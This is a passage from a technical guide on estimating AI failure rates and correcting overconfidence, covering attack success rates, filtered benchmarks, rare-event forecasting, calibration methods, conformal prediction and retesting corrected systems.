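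Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate (the share of attacks that make a system misbehave) is meaningful only as an estimate for a stated distribution of attacks. The rate also depends on how testers count successes. Some studies try each prompt many times and record a success if any attempt works. A system with a 2% chance of failing on each attempt at a prompt has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 50 independent attempts ($1-0.98^{50}$), so two testers could correctly report 2% and 64% for the same system.

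### Test sets built from failures

Benchmarks have the same problem if they keep questions because models failed them, as Humanity's Last Exam and Humanity's First Exam did. This filter most lowers the scores of the models used to choose the questions, so one of two equally good models can score much worse than the other.

Researchers measured this effect on older language models by removing from existing test sets the questions that simple classifiers could answer using a model's internal representations. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), RoBERTa scored over 90% on a full set of language questions but 66.2% on those that remained after filtering with RoBERTa itself, so the same model's error rate more than tripled.

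Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, repeated the filtering with 18 models. Most scored 80–90% on the same full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Almost every model dropped several places in the ranking when its own pretrained model was the filter, except the weakest, which were already near the bottom. Human labellers also agreed less often about the remaining questions, so some of the apparent errors may come from doubtful labels.

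Modern benchmarks often filter questions with a panel of models, for example by keeping only those that fewer than half of the panel can answer. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows that being on the panel can lower a model's score but never raise it. A model's vote matters only when the other votes don't settle whether the question stays. In that case, the benchmark keeps the question if the model fails it and drops it if the model passes.

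Li measured this penalty by replacing panel members with outside models. On a set of programming tasks, a member lost 4.07 points with a panel of 8 models and 0.39 points with a panel of 96. Members of a panel of 8 still lost 1.24 points when Li scored them on a different version of the prompts, which played no part in the selection. Models that had not voted lost 0.66 points if half of the panel came from their model family.

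Filtering can distort model rankings less than it distorts error rates. Li also examined the questions that the benchmark MMLU-Pro kept from its predecessor after filtering and review. Among systems that scored clearly above guessing, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, about as many as in random subsets of the same size. A filtered test set can therefore still help compare models outside the panel, but its error rate does not apply to questions in general.

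### Drawing a fresh sample from each pattern

To estimate a failure rate, testers need to treat each pattern found in the search as a group of inputs and draw a new sample from it. For example, if a search finds 25 wrong answers about papers by people who are better known for their companies than for their research, testers would sample new questions about such papers and measure the fraction the system gets wrong.

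1. Write the pattern as a rule that sorts inputs without running the system.
2. List or generate inputs that fit the rule, leave out everything the search tried, and draw from the rest at random.
3. Check every answer, including those that look right. To estimate the rate of confident errors, count only the wrong answers above the confidence threshold.
4. Draw another random sample from the inputs that fit none of the patterns, because the search may have missed some.

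If the system gets 90 of 200 fresh questions wrong, its estimated error rate on the slice is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 52%. This estimate excludes the original 25 failures because the search kept only wrong answers, and some of those may have depended on a particular phrasing. The ratio of errors found to errors expected can't replace testing fresh questions, because it describes only the inputs that the search selected.

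### Weighting each slice by its share of use

The overall error rate is the average of the slices' error rates, weighted by how often each slice occurs in real use. If slice *s* has error rate $e_s$ and makes up a share $w_s$ of use, then

$$E = \sum_s w_s\,e_s$$

The hypothetical system described earlier was wrong on 12% of familiar inputs and 45% of novel ones, so its overall error rate depends heavily on how common novel inputs are.

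| Novel inputs, share of use | Errors on familiar inputs, share of all answers | Errors on novel inputs, share of all answers | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.8% | 0.9% | 12.7% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| 30% | 8.4% | 13.5% | 21.9% |

A tester who ignored the weights could get a very different answer. Pooling 24 errors on 200 familiar inputs with 90 errors on 200 novel ones gives 114 errors out of 400, or 28.5%. That is the correct overall error rate only if half of all real inputs are novel.

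The weighted estimate has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_s w_s^2\,\frac{e_s(1-e_s)}{n_s}}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of inputs tested in slice *s*. With 200 inputs per slice and novel inputs at 10% of use, the 95% margin is about ±4 points. Uncertainty about the shares can matter more. If novel inputs might make up anywhere from 2% to 30% of use, the estimate varies by 9 points, and testing more inputs will not narrow that range.

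Developers can use their usage records to find the share of each kind of request, or they can sample from the records directly. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation samples directly. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, has an unreleased model write a new one, and counts the undesired replies. Each kind of request appears in the sample about as often as it does in the records, so the result doesn't need to be weighted.

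*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares these estimates with the rates OpenAI measured after release, for behaviours whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation's estimate was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of 11 cases, and closer than the estimate from a set of deliberately challenging prompts in 4 of 4. These samples are small, and if the simulation and the previous model's rate were equally good predictors, the simulation would still be closer in at least 8 of 11 cases about 11% of the time. For GPT-5 models, the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

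Outside testers can rarely copy this method because, as OpenAI acknowledges, labs usually cannot share private conversations. Outside testers can still publish the error rate of each slice and show the overall rate for several plausible values of each slice's share, as in the table above.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting applies the same correction to individual inputs. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits a 2000 paper by Shimodaira with introducing it for cases where training and real inputs differ. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input *x* in real use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. With $y_i = 0$ for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, the estimated error rate is

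$$\hat{E} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,(1-y_i)$$

An error counts for less than one if that kind of input is more common in the test than in use, and for more than one if it is less common. In the example with 400 inputs, novel inputs make up half of the test but 10% of use, so each has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Each familiar input has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The estimate is (24 × 1.8 + 90 × 0.2)/400 = 15.3%, the same as before.

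The formula can't be applied to single inputs because nobody knows $p(x)$ for them. An attacking model might write a prompt that no user would ever type, or one that thousands of people will copy once someone posts it online. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) raises the same objection to importance sampling over a model's inputs, which requires their exact probabilities. The paper adds that this method often finds no input that triggers the rarest failures, so its estimate falls to zero.

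Even when the frequencies are known, the estimate can be unreliable if the test rarely includes something that is common in use. Suppose that one of 400 test inputs represents half of all use, so it has a weight of about 200, and the others share the remaining weight equally. The estimate is then at least 50% if the system gets that input wrong and at most 50% if it gets it right. By a common measure, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of input *i*, the effective sample size is only about 4. The problem is worse for inputs with $q(x) = 0$, because they never appear in the test and no weighting can account for them.

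*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reduces these problems by going back to slices. A tester writes simple rules about how real use might differ from the test, such as whether a sentence contains "not". The method calculates the weights by comparing how often each combination of slices occurs in the test and in an unlabelled sample of real inputs. Its estimates were up to three times as accurate as those from standard methods. But the rules have to capture the differences that affect errors, and the test needs some examples from every relevant slice. Like any importance weighting, the method also assumes that the right answer to a given input is the same in the test and in use.

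### Margins of error and the rule of three

The usual formula for a 95% interval, $e \pm 1.96\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$, fails when errors are rare. If a test finds no errors, the interval has zero width, as if the tester had proved that the system never fails. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, advises against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. An exact binomial interval is safer. For example, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that 4 failures in 328 prompts are consistent with a true rate from 0.33% to 3.09%.

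For a test with no failures, there is a shortcut. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 1% if there are no failures in 300 independent trials, and below 0.1% if there are none in 3,000.

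The rule assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a result of zero. If a checker catches only 60% of wrong answers, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 trials with no detected failures is 3/(0.6 × 300), or about 1.7%.

### Close variants are not independent trials

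Ten rewordings of one question provide less information than ten unrelated questions. If the system knows the relevant fact, it will probably answer all ten correctly, and the last nine answers tell the tester little. Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ between results in the same family. With *m* variants per family, *n* prompts are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

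independent ones. The table applies this to 300 prompts without a failure.

| How the 300 prompts are related | Equivalent independent prompts | Approximate limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 families of ten, ρ = 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 30 families of ten, ρ = 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 30 families of ten, ρ = 1 | 30 | 10% |

Kaur warns that the rule of three is only approximate with this number, and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly. When a test does find failures, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat a family as one observation if its results are identical and as separate observations if the results are unrelated.

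Testers should measure the correlation instead of assuming it, because it can be low even between close variants, as it was for GPT-6.2 Sol on Humanity's First Exam.

A report also needs to define what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is the published evaluation of Claude 2, in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced harmful responses. The rate per prompt is 4 out of 328. The rate per response is closer to what users experience, but nobody outside the company can calculate it because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. In an adaptive search, where an expert might try a hundred prompts and base each one on the previous result, Kaur counts the whole attempt as a single trial.

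### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The rule of three limits a rare failure rate but does not estimate it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring how close it came to causing a failure. Their method forecasts the worst query in a large number from the results of a much smaller test:

1. Draw a random sample of queries from the expected use.
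2. Estimate the probability $p_i$ that a response to query *i* is a failure. The general way is to sample many responses and count the failures.
3. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$, which spreads out the very small values.
4. Take the ten highest scores. In a sample of 1,000 queries, the tenth highest marks the riskiest 1 in 100 and the highest marks the riskiest 1 in 1,000. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of these shares.
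5. Extend the line to the riskiest 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. According to this theory, the upper ends of many distributions take one of three shapes. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, for which these points fall on a line.

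Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries fail at least 0.1% of the time and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 fail at least 1% of the time. If $p$ is the failure rate, $-\log p$ falls from 6.91 to 4.61, which is two thirds of its earlier value. If it shrinks by the same ratio with each further tenfold increase in rarity, the worst query in 10,000 should fail about 4.6% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 13% of the time.

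Jones and colleagues tested this on requests that Claude models are trained to refuse. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. A forecast based on only ten scores is also sensitive to which queries are in the sample.

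For most of these results, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific forbidden answer from the model's token probabilities rather than sampling repeatedly, which would have taken a lot of compute. They also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 100 to 500 sampled responses per query. In that test, the forecasts were off by 17 percentage points on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

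The method may suit occasional failures better than the consistent errors that matter most for overconfidence. A question that a model gets wrong in every trial, like the car-wash question, has an estimated failure probability of 100% and an infinite score, while one it always gets right has a score of minus infinity. If most questions are at either extreme, there is no smooth curve to extend, and testers have to count errors in a random sample instead.

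### Sampling from a model that fails more often

The expensive step in these forecasts is estimating a very small failure probability for each query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this by applying importance weighting to a model's responses instead of its inputs. They alter the model's internal activity so that it fails more often, then sample from the altered model. For response *x* to query *c*, with $h(x) = 1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* samples is

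$$\hat{p}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i \mid c)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 responses from the altered model are failures, and that each was 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated failure rate is then (200/2,000)/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 1,000 times would probably have found no failures. Weighting responses in this way avoids the main problem with weighting inputs, because anyone with the model's weights can calculate each response's probability under both models exactly.

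On five fairly small open-weight models, the method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could measure failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. Angell and colleagues also tested it on hallucination, using 20 leading questions on two of the models, and it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size.

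The altered model has to produce the same kinds of failure as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the altered model rarely produces some of them, a few responses get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but regularly shift the sampling budget towards partial responses that look likely to end in failure.

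A precise estimate of how often a model fails on one query is a poor guide to how often it fails on similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more harmful. Rewording often changed the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. In one case, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

They then used the estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries. If a share $F(\tau)$ of queries has a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is

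$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

Forecasts based on 30% of the reworded queries were accurate for the other 70%. But the researchers split the queries at random, so nearly every original question had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method works for new wordings of known questions, which is easier than making forecasts for new questions.

### Inputs that the test could not include

Both forecasting methods assume that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when it is false. Their forecasts covered more queries than the test, but of the same kinds. Novel inputs break the assumption because they include new topics, new uses of the model and attacks that people invent after its release. If the test includes none of these, the fitted line describes only the risks from the kinds of query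 that were tested.

Recent conversations and small trial releases make the test more realistic, but they can't include uses that haven't started yet. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast as real queries arrive. A developer could also check past forecasts by fitting the line to one month's queries and comparing the resulting forecast with the next month's queries.

Testers can at least show how much depends on what they left out. If a share *u* of use lies outside every tested slice, and the error rate on the rest is at most *e*, then the overall error rate could be as high as

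$$(1-u)\,e + u$$

Suppose a system makes no errors on 300 independent familiar inputs, so *e* is 1%. If 10% of real inputs are of kinds nobody has tested, the overall error rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%. Testing a million more familiar inputs without finding an error would lower that limit only to about 10%.

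## Correcting overconfidence and testing again on new cases

Once testers know how overconfident a system is on novel inputs, its developers can adjust its confidence figures, train it to report better ones, or keep it from acting on doubtful answers. Adjusting the figures takes the least effort, and it can work very well on familiar kinds of input. For example, Platt scaling lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's expected calibration error far more than a fault-finding review did. But a correction learned from one kind of input often fails on another, so developers need to test it on kinds they did not use to build it.

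### Why one temperature is not enough

If a model gives *K* options the raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, temperature scaling with a constant *T* gives option *i* the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The most probable answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose the *T* that minimises the average of $-\log p$ over a set of labelled examples, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), the standard reference, calls temperature scaling the simplest and fastest of the methods it compared, and often the most effective.

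If a system gives only one confidence figure *c* per answer, developers can instead divide the log-odds of *c*, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, by *T*. The table shows the results for the hypothetical system described earlier, where a tenth of inputs are novel.

| | Confidence on familiar inputs (88% right) | Confidence on novel inputs (55% right) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90% | 85% |
| *T* = 1.10, fitted to familiar inputs | 88% | 83% |
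| *T* = 1.22, fitted to everyday use | 86% | 80% |
| *T* = 8.6, fitted to novel inputs | 56% | 55% |

The third row shows what developers would get from a random sample of real inputs. The pooled gap falls from 4.8 points to about half a point, but the system is still overconfident by about 25 points on novel inputs. The temperature that corrects this overconfidence makes the system underconfident by 32 points on familiar inputs.

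In this version, temperature scaling also can't move a confidence figure from above 50% to below it, so it could not correct a slice where the system reports 85% and is right 40% of the time. Platt scaling can, because it adds a constant to the log-odds as well as rescaling them. But any correction that uses only the confidence figure will give a familiar answer at 85% and a novel answer at 85% the same corrected figure. To correct them differently, developers need a rule for identifying which slice an answer belongs to and labelled examples from each slice.

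In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty on shifted data. According to Dogah's summary, calibration got worse even where accuracy partly held up. A correction fitted to clean data may do little to help. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), one satellite-imaging model's ECE on cloudy images was 40.0 points before temperature scaling and 40.3 after.

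A temperature fitted to data from a different domain can also make calibration worse. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on multiple-choice questions. A temperature from a different domain raised Llama-3.1's ECE from 17.8 to 25.1 points, while one fitted to the same kind of questions lowered it to 2.2. With the outside temperature, Vicuna's calibration also got worse, but Mistral's improved somewhat, and OLMo 2's improved almost as much as it did with matching data. Nobody could have told from the familiar data which models would get worse.

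### What a few labels from the new domain add

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, measured how often a correction fitted to one domain, such as school mathematics, does harm when applied to another, such as summarisation. They used language models as judges to estimate the probability that another model's answer was right, and fitted corrections separately for each judge. Their main experiment covered 448 of these transfers between domains. They counted a transfer as harmful if the Brier score was worse than with no correction.

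| Correction | Labels from the new domain | Average change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature from one other domain | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature from all other domains | 0 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature from the new domain | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling from one other domain | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling from the new domain | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |

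Using 16 new labels cut harmful transfers from 34% to 12% with Platt scaling, but only from 13% to 9% with temperature scaling. The paper's abstract compares the 34% with the 9%, so the difference it reports reflects a change in method as well as in data.

The temperature results are less impressive than they look, because much of the benefit of a borrowed temperature could come from pushing badly inflated figures towards 50%, which would help almost any very overconfident judge. The judges' average Brier score was 0.414 before correction. Reporting 50% every time would lower it to 0.25, an improvement of 0.164, and a borrowed temperature improved it by slightly less.

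Stronger judges are a harder test of these corrections because their original confidence figures are better. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling from another domain made 55% of transfers worse, while 16 labels from the new domain still helped on average. The pattern was the same for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Platt scaling from another domain raised its Brier score by 0.052, while Platt scaling with 16 new labels lowered it by 0.052 and made no transfer worse. The Claude result covers one judge and 56 transfers, with only 24 test questions per domain, but it suggests that corrections from another domain become riskier as models improve.

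Importance weighting did not improve corrections borrowed from another domain. Afrin and Shihab tried to give more weight to examples that resembled the new domain, but a simple classifier could tell the two domains' questions apart almost perfectly. With so little overlap, the weights came out nearly equal, and the average Brier score was the same as without them. Novel inputs will often cause this problem because, by definition, the old data contain little like them.

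The classifier *Baszta*, which flags unsafe Polish text, was underconfident on a new dataset, but correcting it also required new labels. *Baszta* (2026) reports that Platt scaling fitted to familiar data raised its F1, averaged over categories, only from 0.18 to 0.22. A later version, with a separate temperature and threshold for each category, scored 0.70. The paper concludes that temperature scaling transfers where Platt scaling does not, but the developers had fitted those temperatures to 172 labelled examples from the new dataset.

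### Training a model to report better confidence

Developers can also reward a model for accurate confidence figures during training. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two reasoning models to give one figure before they start reasoning and another after they answer. During training, a model attempts each problem several times. If 3 of 8 attempts succeed, the target *t* for the first figure is 0.375 in all eight. The target for the second figure is 1 in the three successful attempts and 0 in the others. Each figure *p* earns a reward of

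$$1 - (p - t)^2$$

on top of the reward for a right answer. On average, this reward is highest when *p* equals the true probability of success, so inflating the figure doesn't pay.

The training data were 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table compares CALIBER with the same models trained only to give right answers. It uses the confidence the models state after answering. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

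| ECE in points | 7B, right answers only | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, right answers only | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 21.1 | 2.8 | 16.2 | 2.2 |
| GPQA | 60.9 | 9.3 | 40.0 | 2.5 |
| TriviaQA | 31.7 | 8.2 | 41.8 | 11.1 |
| SimpleQA | 78.9 | 29.6 | 94.2 | 39.9 |

When the larger model's accuracy fell from 82% on mathematics to 58% on GPQA, its confidence fell too, which is impressive because it had never received a calibration reward for a science question. Its AUROC of 0.73 shows that its confidence also helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The smaller model's improvement on GPQA is less useful, because its AUROC only rose from 0.584 before this training to 0.585, and its Brier score was slightly worse than if it had always reported its average accuracy as its confidence.

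On SimpleQA, both models were right only about 5% of the time. The larger model's ECE of 39.9 points is consistent with a mean confidence of around 45%. That is far better than near-certainty, but it would still lead a user to expect nearly half the answers to be right, when only about one in 20 was.

In one of the study's control experiments, a test on familiar problems alone could not have shown which of two versions of the model was better calibrated. Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets for the model's two confidence figures, so that the figure it gave before reasoning had to predict one particular attempt and the figure it gave after answering had to predict the average. On mathematics, the two versions of the 7B model were about equally well calibrated, with an ECE of 2.4 points for the swapped version and 2.8 for CALIBER. On SimpleQA, the swapped version's ECE was 52.9 points,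 compared with 29.6 for CALIBER.

### Calibrating without an answer key

Both approaches so far need answers that have been checked for correctness. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) replaces them with a signal that is much easier to collect. The developer samples two answers to each question and records a 1 if they agree and a 0 if they don't.

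Each record is 1 if the model repeats its answer and 0 if it doesn't, so if the model would repeat its answer with probability *s*, the record's expected value is *s*. A single record is a poor estimate of *s*, but averaging the records over many questions with similar token probabilities estimates how consistent the model is at that level. The method fits a rising curve from the original score to the rate of agreement. A second version first learns a new score from the model's internal activity. When the method is in use, the model answers each question only once.

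Zollo and colleagues tested the method on nine reasoning models. When they fitted it to mathematics problems in some languages and tested it on others, the version with the learned score had an average ECE of 7.6 points, compared with 13.5 for raw token probabilities. For transfers between sets of general questions, the figures were 15.7 and 29.0. For transfers between two sets of mathematics problems, they were nearly equal, at 9.5 and 10.1, and the simpler version did worse than no correction, at 14.0.

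The method calibrates confidence to consistency, so it works only to the extent that consistent answers tend to be right. Yax and colleagues found that confidence training with checked answers drifts towards consistency on unfamiliar questions, whereas this method targets consistency from the start. It is a reasonable way to correct unstable guesses, but it can't correct errors that stay the same each time the question is repeated.

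### When the ranking survives but the figures do not

The worst failure of a correction on new data involves a video model. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained a probe to estimate from the model's internal activity whether the frames so far contain the evidence needed to answer a question. A system could use this estimate to decide when to answer, just as it could use the probability that its answer is right, although the two are different quantities.

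On three sets of videos like those in its training, the probe's ECE was 10 to 14 points. On OVO-Bench, an outside benchmark, it was 81 points. Only 13% of the video segments there contained the evidence, but the probe's average estimate was 94%, and it classed 99% of the segments as ready. Its ranking was much less affected, with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.83 for a probe trained on that benchmark.

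Resetting the probe's threshold with eight labelled videos raised its accuracy from 14% to 86%, but always answering "not ready" would have been right 87% of the time. With the new threshold, the system no longer answered too early almost every time, though its yes-or-no decisions were no better than a constant answer. The useful information was in the probe's ranking, which could still help choose the best moment to answer.

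In all three studies, calibration was worse on average on data the developers had not fitted to, but the size of the drop varied. CALIBER's larger model stayed well calibrated on GPQA without any new labels, while the video probe's figures became useless. One likely reason for the difference is how far the base rate moved. The evidence was present in 69% of the probe's training segments but only 13% of the OVO-Bench segments, and CALIBER also did worst where accuracy had fallen furthest. The comparison is loose because the three methods predict different things: whether an answer is right, whether the model would repeat it, and whether the evidence has appeared.

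A developer can't rule out the bad case by looking at unlabeled new inputs. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a simple example of two worlds that have identical inputs and identical scores, but where the answers are right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. A correction that uses no labels must give the same figure in both, so it is off by at least 25 points in one of them. To tell which world the system is in, the developer needs either an assumption about the new domain or some checked answers from it.

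### Changing a system's settings

Changing a system's settings can also invalidate its calibration, even when the inputs stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) show this in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* for conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

1. Take 99 questions with known answers. For each, calculate one minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
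2. Sort these scores from low to high and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.80.
3. For a new question, return every option with a score of at most 0.80, which means a probability of at least 20%.

The method guarantees at least 90% coverage if the new question comes from the same source as the 99 and the model runs in the same way. The guarantee applies to the average over all questions. If a tenth of them are novel, coverage of 94% on familiar questions and 54% on novel ones would satisfy it.

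Suppose a model assigns three options probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, and the set contains the first two. If someone later halves the model's temperature, the same scores become 81%, 14% and 5%, and the second option drops out of the set. The set is then wrong whenever the second option is the right answer.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small language models under 12 combinations of temperature and quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, coverage averaged 90.2% when the settings matched those used for calibration. Coverage averaged 63.9% when the settings differed, and 50.8% with the worst choice of calibration settings. It fell less on the other three benchmarks. Temperature could vary along with quantization in the main comparisons, so they don't show how much quantization alone lowers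 coverage.

Developers can protect against this by calibrating under every setting they might use and keeping the most cautious cut-off. This restored coverage in nearly all cases, but made the sets larger and so less informative. Alternatively, they can record the settings with every calibration result and recalibrate whenever the settings change.

### Handing over doubtful answers

A system doesn't have to act on every answer. A common rule is to accept an answer if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise decline or hand the question to a person. If a check by a person costs *h* and an accepted error costs *L*, then accepting an answer with probability *p* of being right is cheaper when

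$$p > 1 - \frac{h}{L}$$

assuming that the person is always right. With a $20 check and a $100 error, the threshold is 80%.

The rule works only if the confidence figures are accurate. The hypothetical system reports 90% confidence on familiar inputs and 85% on novel ones, so it accepts every answer. An accepted familiar answer costs $12 on average, which is less than a check, but an accepted novel answer costs $45, more than twice as much as a check. Fitting a temperature to everyday use does not help, because novel answers still have 80.5% confidence and pass.

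Recalibration can also disrupt an acceptance rule that worked. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling fitted on other domains and kept the threshold at 50%, the judges accepted 37% of answers instead of 74%, and the average loss from decisions rose. Rescaling with a rising curve keeps the answers in the same order, so developers could have moved the threshold to accept the same answers as before. They need to choose the threshold again after any change to the confidence scores.

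Declining the least confident answers raises accuracy on the rest if confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Zollo and colleagues' learned score raised accuracy more than the models' stated confidence did at every abstention rate they tried, although they tested the score on the same kinds of questions they had fitted it to. Errors with confidence above the threshold still get through. Declining every answer below 80% confidence would have let through nearly all the errors of Apple's on-device model, and a stricter threshold would not have helped much, because the model's confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

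Confident errors need safeguards that do not depend on the system's confidence. If a search has found a pattern of these errors, such as in questions about the papers of people known mainly for their companies, developers can send every question that fits the pattern to a person or a database, whatever confidence the system reports. They can also have people check a random sample of accepted answers. Of the two safeguards, only the random check could reveal a pattern nobody has found yet.

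### Testing the corrected system

A retest has to show that the correction works on cases its developers did not have in mind and has not simply made the system less confident about everything.

1. Hold out whole kinds of novelty. If developers fitted the correction to problems with new numbers and irrelevant passages, test it on new scenarios or scrambled text. Splitting items at random puts near-copies on both sides. Even separate benchmarks can overlap, as Ben-Ami and colleagues found when two of theirs shared 221 videos. With both benchmarks left out of training together, the probe kept 92% of its usual AUROC on unseen benchmarks; with only one left out at a time, it appeared to keep 95%.
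2. Run the old and new versions on the same familiar and novel inputs, with the settings planned for real use, and report both versions' results by slice.
3. Compare the change in the gap across slices. Lowering every figure by 15 points would halve the hypothetical system's gap on novel inputs, from 30 points to 15, but it would also turn a gap of 2 points on familiar inputs into underconfidence of 13. The difference between the slices would still be 28 points, so the system would be no better at telling when it is on unfamiliar ground.
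4. Check enough answers. Sixteen labels may be enough to fit a temperature, but they can't show that it worked. At 55% accuracy, the 95% margin is about ±24 points with 16 answers, and it takes about 380 to reach ±5.
5. Let the attacker adapt. Replaying old failures shows only that the developers fixed those. In Go, attackers that trained against the defended programs beat them again. Testers should start a new search against the corrected system, tell the people or models running it how the correction works, and let them query it as often as before.
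6. Keep one kind of novelty for a single final test. Each time developers adjust the correction after seeing a result, the cases behind that result become part of the data they fitted it to.
7. Set the search budget in advance, including any expert time, and use the same budget before and after. Publish it, and say when the last new pattern turned up. If the search found its latest pattern at query 1,900 of 2,000, it probably stopped too soon.
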